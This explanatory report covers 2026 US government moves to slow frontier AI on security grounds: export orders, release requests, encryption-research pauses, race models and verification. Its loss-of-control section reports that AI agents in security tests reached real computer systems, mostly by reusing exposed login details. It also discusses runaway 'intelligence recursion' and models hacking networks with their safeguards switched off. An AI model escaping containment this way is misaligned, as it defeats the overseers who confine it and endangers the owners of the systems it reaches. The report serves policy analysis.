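# Government instructions to slow AI development on national-security grounds: their reasons, their force and the doubts about their motives

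## What it means for a government to tell an AI developer to slow down

A government that tells an AI developer to slow down wants a private company to hold back work it could otherwise do. The company may have to avoid a research question, stop building a model, delay selling one, or withhold it from some customers. US federal officials began slowing developers in this way in 2026. They cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, persuaded OpenAI to release a model in stages, and reportedly asked several companies to stop studying how AI might break encryption. That year President Donald Trump rejected any general slowdown because he did not want to give up the American lead over China.

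An instruction, in the broad sense, is any direction from a government to a developer to hold back, whether or not it is legally binding. The models concerned are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Officials worry most about these models' ability to work with computer code. The German broadcaster DW attributed the June restrictions to a fear that foreign militaries or intelligence services, including Russian and Chinese ones, would use such models to exploit weaknesses in software. People who repair software want the same ability, so holding a model back hurts defence as well as sales.

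### The agencies and the companies

No single American agency has charge of frontier AI. Several bodies share the work, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Body | What it can do |
|---|---|
| White House | The president directs the agencies by executive order; his cyber and science offices can approach a company directly |
| Commerce Department | Can bar transfers of technology to foreigners; its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models |
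| National Security Agency (NSA) | Breaks foreign codes, protects government communications and judges how dangerous a model's hacking skills are |
| Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies, the NSA among them |
| Pentagon | Buys AI, and can ban a supplier from military use |
| Developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others) | Can comply, decline a request, object in public or go to court |

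Much of this division of labour comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires the agencies to develop a classified set of tests for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting White House officials and others, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

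In early October Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) argues that the NSA's unpublicised work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, since he oversees the agency. This is a journalist's inference, but a reasonable one, because the article also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models by attacking them.

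These bodies do not all want the same thing. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that in the spring, economic and technology officials feared rules that would complicate the use of AI, while security officials feared a major AI-enabled cyberattack. Parts of a single department can also disagree. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's Mythos model on an "experimental" basis after the Pentagon had banned the company.

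Officials also depend on developers for much of what they know. Company researchers testing unreleased models found the encryption weaknesses that led to the public warnings in December. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had found the weaknesses separately and promptly reported them to the government (Anthropic, 2026). If a developer kept such a finding to itself, the agencies would have little to act on.

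### The year 2026 in outline

- February: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the military could have the company's models only with assurances against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.
- May: Trump scrapped a draft executive order, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, that would have made companies submit their models for a safety review of 90 days.
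- 2 June: Trump signed the order with the voluntary scheme in its place.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and by the account in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) it lifted the controls on 30 June.
- Late June: Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to partners that the government had approved, a restriction that ended with the broad launch of 9 July, which Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) covered.
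- August: Officials told the largest developers that the government would review new models for their usefulness in making biological weapons or breaking into classified systems, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.
- September: Trump dismissed calls for a coordinated slowdown that had the support of leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reported.
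- 2 December: The NSA and two other federal cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use, though Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat".
- 6 December: VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause such research, an account that the NSA disputed by 8 December, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

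### Research, training, release and access

"Slowing AI" can mean interfering with a developer at quite different points, and the costs depend heavily on which one.

A government can try to stop a line of research, such as the search for flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two such flaws. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the company's researchers found a way to weaken HAWK, a method of proving who sent a message that is designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use. If a developer paused work like this, its customers would notice nothing, because the models would go on running as before. The models would also keep their abilities, and researchers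 would keep the results they already had. A pause could also remove a precaution, since Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic skills partly to learn what the models can do before release.

A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. Halting one delays the next model, weakens it or prevents it altogether. None of the American instructions in the timeline halted a training run. But a general slowdown of the kind Trump refused would eventually have to cover training too, because a developer barred from selling its finished model can still train a better one.

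Limits on release apply once a model exists. OpenAI had already built GPT-5.6 when officials asked it to release the model first to a small group of partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped for a wider launch a couple of weeks later. A developer under such a restriction loses time and revenue, but it keeps the model and can use it in its own work, as can the approved partners.

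Governments can also leave a model on the market but bar particular users. In June this turned out to be one of the harshest measures, though it looks like the mildest. The Commerce Department's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order also applied to the company's own foreign employees, some of whom had helped build the technology, so it affected the laboratory as well as customers. Judging how much an instruction slows AI therefore requires looking at what the developer must do to obey it.

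### Order, request and condition

Instructions also differ in their force. An order is legally binding. If the Commerce Department writes to Larkfield, an invented developer, that no foreign national may use its new model from midnight, Larkfield breaks the law by leaving the service running for them. The letter that Anthropic received on 12 June was an order of this type. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, identified it as a private "is-informed" letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Export controls are laws that limit the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complied with the order but rejected the reasoning behind it.

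A developer that receives a request is legally free to refuse it. If an official telephones Larkfield and asks it to wait three weeks, no court will punish Larkfield for saying no, although the official may hold the refusal against it later. OpenAI described its own case as a request, and Fortune (2026) contrasted the company's account of a voluntary limit with the position of Anthropic, which had no choice. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

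It is harder to say how freely OpenAI acted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, a source told Axios. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the administration had approved the launch, a White House official objected: "No such permission is required or granted." The text of the June order supports that statement. But OpenAI had seen its rival Anthropic lose two models less than two weeks before its own limited launch became public, so it had good reason to treat a request as more than a request. Still, OpenAI had been discussing the launch with officials since before the order to Anthropic, which is some evidence that it acted freely.

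A condition ties the government's request to something the developer wants. The Pentagon offers Larkfield a large contract, provided that the company shows its next model to nobody else until spring. Larkfield can refuse, but it then loses the contract. The Air Force applied the same kind of pressure for a different purpose in July, when it warned its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to disregard the warning for the time being.

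A condition may be hard for outsiders to recognise, because the government and the developer need not write it down. On the day the export controls ended, Anthropic announced that it would give the government expanded early access to its most capable models, assign staff to work with official testers and set aside computing power for government research. The company described these promises as a mixture of existing cooperation and its own new proposals, and did not say it had made them in exchange for getting its models back. The timing gives reason to suspect such an exchange but does not prove it.

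Some instructions may never become public. VandeHei reported that the administration had privately rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. That is hard to reconcile with the White House official's assurance in July that decisions about release "rest entirely with the companies". VandeHei did not name the models or say how officials had conveyed their objections, so it is unclear whether the developers received orders or gave way to requests.

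### Danger, motive and profit

People who argue about these instructions often confuse three questions: whether the stated danger is real, whether that danger is the reason for the instruction, and whether anyone profited from knowing about the instruction early. Each question requires different evidence, and answering yes to one does not settle the others.

Whether a danger is real is a technical question that researchers can settle by repeating a test or checking a proof. The best evidence so far for the encryption weaknesses is that two competing companies found them separately. The companies' joint statement of 5 December adds less evidence than it might seem to, because *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the government and the companies as coordinating that day to calm fears. How much outsiders can check will depend on how much the companies disclose,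 which they have been deciding in consultation with the government.

Officials' motives depend on what they knew and wanted when they acted. They may use a real danger as a pretext for acting on other grounds, or they may be sincerely mistaken about the danger. The June order shows that the danger and the motive are separate issues. Anthropic argued that the danger was minor, but a senior administration official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns had brought on the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). That is partly a complaint about conduct and trust, which no test of the model could confirm or refute.

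Trading records, rather than laboratory tests or official memos, would show whether anyone profited. There was an opportunity to do so in the encryption affair. By VandeHei's account, the private conversations between the administration and the companies began in the summer and stayed secret for months, so people on both sides knew something that investors did not. When the warnings became public, they "rattled markets", in the words of Caputo and colleagues. Neither the secrecy nor the market reaction shows that anyone traded. Even proof of a trade would not establish the motive for the warning, since a colleague could sell shares the night before an official issued an honest warning. Profit would explain the instruction only if somebody had issued it, or chosen its timing, to move prices.

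## Security reasons for holding back

A government that gives a security reason for slowing a developer commits itself, at least roughly, to what it should slow and when it should stop. For example, the fear that customers will misuse a model gives officials no reason to halt its training, and delaying its sale would do little to keep it from escaping the laboratory. Five security reasons recur in the debate about frontier AI, and they differ in whether they justify slowing research, training, release or access.

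| Reason | What to slow | For how long | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights or findings | Research and training; access too, if rivals copy a model by questioning it | Until the developer improves its security, probably months | Outside testers try to steal the secrets and fail |
| Time to defend | Research into the flaw, or release of a model that can find it | As long as the repair takes: weeks for a browser, years for encryption | Users have installed the repair, or attackers have the flaw anyway |
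| Misuse by customers | Release, or access for unvetted users | Months for hacking; indefinitely for biological weapons | Safeguards withstand attack, or anyone can download an equally capable model |
| Loss of control | Training, and the developer's own use of its agents | No fixed date | Testers find that the developer can contain and stop the agents |
| Instability between states | Training of the most advanced systems, in every rival state | As long as the rivals hold back too | A lasting settlement removes the threat, or a rival breaks the limits |

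Officials may be sincere even when an instruction fits its stated security reason badly, because they often use whatever legal power they have, however crude. The bad fit still needs explaining. A good fit is only limited evidence of sincerity, since an official inventing a reason would choose a plausible one.

### Theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, and can try to remove its safeguards. Research findings are even easier to steal, because a new way of attacking a cipher may fit on a few pages. If a laboratory cannot keep its secrets, its work also helps its rivals, so a government may prefer that nobody does the work yet. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the encryption research and come closer to breaking encryption itself.

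The best public evidence of copying concerns a different method, distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of another. In September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cyber agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of using it to copy American models on a large scale. MeriTalk reported that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* makes clear that the agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique. They object to companies using it to take restricted capabilities from competitors, with tactics that they called "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China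 is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned in April that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He added that distillation can remove guardrails, though the ones he mentioned were meant to keep a model politically neutral and truthful, not to stop it from helping with weapons.

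A company can distil a model through ordinary customer accounts, without breaking in. The September warning therefore supports closing accounts and limiting access, but it is weak evidence that anyone could steal weights or unpublished research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written by an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, argues that spying on AI companies would be easy. It says that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to watch most companies' projects.

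If that is right, keeping a finished model off the market does little to prevent theft, because the weights are on the company's computers whether or not customers can use the model. Officials worried about theft should be more concerned with research and training than with release. They should also demand better security and lift the restriction once they get it. A government that asked for a pause to prevent theft but showed no interest in the company's security would be hard to believe.

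### Time to defend

One team can find a flaw that thousands of organisations then have to fix. AI is making this mismatch worse in ordinary software. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month. The owners of the affected machines still have to install the fixes.

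Hendrycks and colleagues call the delay in repairing software "patch lag". A browser such as Chrome updates often, so its lag is short. Power grids and water systems can run on unrepaired software for years or even decades, because the operators cannot interrupt the service or the software's maker has gone out of business. Delaying a model's release by a few weeks would help browser users a good deal but would hardly help water companies.

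Replacing encryption takes longer still. Michele Mosca, a Canadian researcher on quantum computing, compared the problem to news that somebody will soon invent a universal lock pick. In *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World* (Mosca, 2015), he observed that most people would want to change their locks before the first burglary. How early they need to start depends on three quantities, which Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, set out as follows:

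- x is the number of years for which the data must stay secret.
- y is the number of years it will take to move to new encryption.
- z is the number of years until somebody can break the present encryption.

If x + y > z, some data will lose their protection too early. The last message under the old encryption goes out in year y and must stay secret until year x + y. If attackers can break that encryption in year z, they can read the message x + y − z years too soon.

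Attackers can copy encrypted traffic today, store it, and read it when a method becomes available in year z, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". New encryption protects new messages but not the copies that an eavesdropper already holds. If x alone is greater than z, a message sent today is already compromised if somebody has recorded it.

Suppose that a ministry's messages must stay secret for five years and that it needs three years to change its encryption. Three years is realistic for a capable organisation. In the spring of 2026 Google set itself a deadline of 2029 (SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration*, 2026), and the internet company Cloudflare chose the same year. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that attackers will be able to break the old encryption in seven years. Messages sent in the first two years will no longer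 be sensitive by then, but messages sent in the third year will be. A pause in research that delayed the break by one year would protect those third-year messages.

| Case | x | y | z | Shortfall in years (x + y − z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| A pause delays the break by a year | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| A pause, but a rival finds the flaw in year seven anyway | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
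| A pause, but the ministry takes an extra year to migrate | 5 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| A pause, for records that must stay secret for 20 years | 20 | 3 | 8 | 15 |

The case of the rival matters most, because z depends on the fastest attacker and not on the company that pauses. The company's research shortens z only if attackers get a flaw through the company, by stealing a finding it has kept secret, reading a publication or using a model that can rediscover the flaw. If a foreign team working independently will finish in year seven, the pause gains nothing. It may even do harm, since the company could have used its discovery to warn the ministry to hurry. The argument from time to defend therefore depends heavily on the argument from theft.

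A pause would do almost nothing to protect the 20-year records. Even with the extra year, anything attackers had recorded over the previous 12 years would still be sensitive when they became able to read it. The pause would protect only the messages from the year before those 12.

A pause makes most sense when replacing the old encryption would take longer (y) than the time left before it can be broken (z). Attackers could then read live traffic as well as old copies, and Mosca warned that systems would collapse "with no quick fix". He also warned that a rushed migration is expensive and produces insecure systems, so an extra year has some value even to an organisation that could barely finish in time without it.

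Nobody knows z, and estimates of it have been falling. Cloudflare brought its own deadline forward after Google and the research group Oratomic published advances in breaking two common types of encryption, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare fast-tracks post-quantum rollout as new research puts encryption on notice* (2026). Mosca had quantum computers in mind, whose progress outsiders can follow to some extent, but a mathematical discovery by an AI model could arrive with no warning.

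Officials who wanted a pause to give defenders time would urge the public to move to better encryption while it lasted, and would end it once the important systems had switched. This urging would suggest they were sincere, because an agency that wanted to keep a flaw for its own codebreaking might request the same pause but would have less reason to hurry anyone into switching.

### Misuse by customers

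A model that helps a company's security staff find weaknesses can also help a criminal find them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help. No model had completed the institute's earlier, weakly defended network until April, when Claude Mythos Preview did so in only three of ten attempts.

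The new network took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs, typically in about 15 hours and with $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his staff had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

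The simulation was easier than a real attack in some respects. No security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported. But the NCSC thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the models could compromise some British company networks. In tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the hard tasks 39 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither model solved any task in the hardest group.

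For a government deciding whether to restrict customers' access, the most important detail is that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore show what someone who stole the weights or defeated the safeguards could do, rather than what an ordinary subscriber could do. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra despite rating it "Critical" for hacking ability, a level it defines partly by whether a model can attack many well-defended real systems without human help. Ability alone is therefore a poor basis for restricting release. Officials who feared misuse would ask how well the safeguards work, and would give vetted defenders access before the general public.

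Such a restriction also becomes less useful over time. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best ones by four to six months on AISI's evidence, and the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. Once they do, a criminal refused access to the American model can use a free one. The delay could be longer, however. AISI measured the gap using progress up to February 2026, and cautioned that the result does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps.

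Many attackers do not need the newest model. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes much of the rise to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. None of the weaknesses involved was new. Holding back an American frontier model would have stopped few of these attacks.

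Biological weapons call for a longer restriction. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could guide a small group through designing a pathogen, obtaining the materials and spreading it. They point to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 despite limited expertise. A pathogen could do far more damage, because it reproduces and may spread before anyone develops a treatment. A short delay in release would achieve little, because human biology can't be patched within a few weeks as software can. Restricting the dangerous knowledge to vetted scientists for as long as the danger lasts, while leaving the rest of the model on sale, would make more sense.

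### Loss of control over AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by running commands on a computer. A developer loses control of an agent when it does things the developer did not intend and cannot readily stop. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, which suggests poor containment as much as exceptional skill.

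Hendrycks and colleagues worry about a much larger failure, which they call an "intelligence recursion". In their illustration, a company builds a system that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues think people would probably lose control, because they would have little time to test each generation before it began designing the next. The summer's incidents show that developers make mistakes in confining the agents they already have, but they are not evidence of a runaway process like this.

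These dangers can arise before a company sells anything. A release restriction would leave the agents running inside the laboratory, so officials who fear these dangers should restrict training and the developer's own use of its agents. They would have no reason to single out foreign customers, and they should treat all developers with comparable agents alike.

The length of the restriction would depend on how much risk officials accept. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the tolerable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to stay close to that standard. Current tests of AI agents probably cannot establish odds that small, so a government that took the figure literally would impose a very long halt. A government that wanted only to prevent a repeat of the summer's events could lift its restriction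 once outside testers had tried and failed to break out of the containment.

### Instability between states

A state may also fear how its rivals will respond to its progress. Suppose one country is close to building an AI system that would give it lasting military superiority. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if the project works, the country's rivals will be at its mercy, and if the project goes wrong, it may release a system that nobody controls. The rivals therefore have a motive to wreck the project before it is finished. They could begin with spying and secret tampering, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

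A government persuaded by this might hold back its own developers so that a rival did not feel forced to attack. It would slow training, because the rival fears the capability itself and cares little who can buy it. It would also have to announce the restriction and let the rival check it, because a secret pause would not reassure the rival.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium. It argues that armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger one, and that without inspection each side would suspect the other of cheating and carry on. It proposes relying instead on the threat of sabotage, supported by inspections. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, but the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name implies. A nuclear power could wait for an attack before retaliating, whereas a state threatening sabotage would have to judge from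 intelligence reports that a foreign computing project had become intolerable, and tell it apart from data centres that serve ordinary customers. A mistake in either judgement could start the conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent. To reduce this danger, the paper proposes agreed steps of escalation and openness about what each data centre is doing.

The instability argument is much stronger for a mutual slowdown that both sides can verify than for stopping alone, which would leave a country exposed if its rival succeeded. Since Trump rejected even a coordinated slowdown, concern about instability is unlikely to explain the American instructions of 2026.

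### The cost to defenders

A pause in research holds back defenders along with attackers. Anthropic's researchers, for example, found a flaw in HAWK, a candidate in the US government's evaluation of new encryption methods, and its designers withdrew it. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, took this as proof that the evaluation worked. He writes for Entrust, a company that sells security products, but the argument doesn't depend on his authority. If the research had been delayed, a weak method might have become a standard, and organisations would then have had to migrate twice.

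Defenders are also using the models directly. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how British officials are trying frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. As late as September, Martin reported record rates of patching and no comparable rise in attacks.

The reply is that attackers benefit more than defenders. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued that month that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and attacks have since increased. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one overlooked weakness, while the defender has to find and repair them all. A discovery that helps both sides can still leave the defender worse off if the repair takes years.

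Each argument is right about a different kind of restriction. Limits on release can favour defenders, because a developer can give them the model first and let them fix the flaws they find, whereas a pause in research gives them nothing to work with. A pause is easiest to justify for encryption already in wide use, which is slow to repair, and hardest for a draft standard such as HAWK, which nobody depends on yet.

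Even for encryption in use, a government need not stop all research. The NSA disputes an account that it wanted to pause certain research. That research had already led the agency to warn the public, and VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than the companies had expected. Researchers could look for weaknesses and report them privately without building a working attack. This would warn defenders and leave less for a thief to steal. The limit on building attacks is hard to keep in practice, because researchers may not know how serious a weakness is until they have tried to exploit it.

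## The race argument against slowing down

Every security reason for slowing a developer faces the objection that a rival may carry on. In September, Trump put it as "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The strongest version of the argument is that advanced AI will give military and economic power to whoever has it, and that China will go on building it whatever the United States does. An American slowdown would therefore not prevent a dangerous system and might only let China have it first. On this view, the leading country can also decide which foreigners use the best models, demand safety standards in return for access, and negotiate limits from strength. A country that slows alone would lose these advantages and gain little safety.

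People who want to slow AI down also take this argument seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that not building the technology may simply leave it to authoritarian powers. He presents his plan for slowing down as a way to gain time without losing the American lead.

### A formal version

Race dynamics are the pressure on each rival to be less cautious because another may get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this pressure. In the model, n teams, which can stand for companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI.

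- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and µ with equal probability.
- Each team chooses a level of caution s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution costs speed.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

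When µ is high, teams differ widely in skill and gain little by cutting corners, but when it is low, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one. Each team chooses the level of caution that is best for it, given the others' choices. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Take two teams (n = 2) that hate the thought of losing (e = 1), with µ = 1.5, and suppose at first that neither knows its own capability or the other's. If a team trims its caution by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, so it loses ε/n. It goes on trimming until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

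s = µ / (en) = 1.5 / 2 = 0.75.

The chance of disaster is therefore 25 per cent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed fully cautious.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability. The stronger team, ahead by Δ, will win, but it can't be as careful as it likes. If its caution is s, the weaker team can overtake it only by cutting its own caution to s − Δ, and would then succeed with that probability. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the weaker team. It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), so the most caution the leader can afford is

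s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1. In other words, the leader's caution equals its lead divided by the hostility between the teams. Chance may produce a large lead or a small one, and averaging over all of them gives the overall probability of disaster:

(µ − e)^(n+1) / (e(n + 1)µ^n) − µ / (e(n + 1)) + 1 = 0.02 − 0.50 + 1 = 0.52.

If each team knows only its own capability, the formula is 1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), which gives 50 per cent. The table shows how changing one feature of the example at a time affects these figures.

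| Case | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams instead of two | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Half the hostility (e = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Skill counts for twice as much (µ = 3) | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The race becomes more dangerous with more rivals or more hostility between them. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that it also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's strength. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. More rivals can reduce the danger in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own strength, because the winner is then less likely to be weak and desperate.

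These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for the companies or countries that build AI, and the model assumes that every team must race, that teams cannot make binding agreements, and that the race happens only once. The model is useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect. Its formula for the leader's caution supports part of the race argument, since a leader that slows alone shrinks Δ and then has less room for caution. The formula also shows that a government could make the race safer by reducing hostility, even if its own developers got no further ahead.

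### Whether the race is worth winning

One reply is that winning the race would be worse than its supporters think. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two beliefs that might lead the United States to race for artificial superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. The beliefs are that such a system would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. They argue that the race would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and would undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma people usually assume, the only difference being which outcome a state likes best.

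| A state's preference | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | It races while the rival holds back | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | It races while the rival holds back |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | It holds back while the rival races | It holds back while the rival races |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so neither side can rely much on the other's promise not to race. In a trust dilemma, a state races only because it fears its rival will, so credible assurances could lead both to stop.

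The danger of the technology determines which of the two describes the real contest. A state that values a safe victory at 1, mutual restraint at 0.7 and a disaster at 0 would prefer to race if it believed that racing unopposed had a 90% chance of ending safely, but would prefer that both sides hold back if it put the chance at 60%. Trump, who calls the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax", has no reason to see a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman can persuade a government that accepts the danger, but they are unlikely to persuade one that doesn't.

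Later work has extended the case. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war, a cost both countries would bear even if nobody built a superintelligence.

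None of this supports stopping alone, because in both columns of the table a state does worst if it holds back while its rival races. The reply therefore counts against Trump's refusal of a coordinated slowdown, but it is only a weak objection to his refusal to slow down unilaterally.

### Spending a lead on caution

Another reply is that a country far enough ahead can slow down without losing the race. This holds in the race model, where a leader whose lead Δ is at least e can be completely cautious and still win. The difficulty is that a real lead may be too short. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on making them safe. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months. This is only a rough guide to the distance between the United States and China,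 since a Chinese laboratory may not release its best model. But if the American lead is close to that, the United States could use it for a few months of caution, not for the year or two that Amodei wants.

Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, the race argument against a short American pause is weaker, because a country with a long lead risks less by giving up some of it.

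### Checking an agreement

An agreement to slow down would need inspections. For these, Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators permanently inside each AI company, with an employee's access, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this. In an early test of outside access, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to keep out details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

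An outside check can therefore satisfy the inspector, but everyone else has to trust the inspector's word. American companies might accept METR's word about one another. China and the United States would need an inspector they both trusted, or evidence that each could examine without learning the other's secrets. Even an inspector with full access may remain unsure. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about it.

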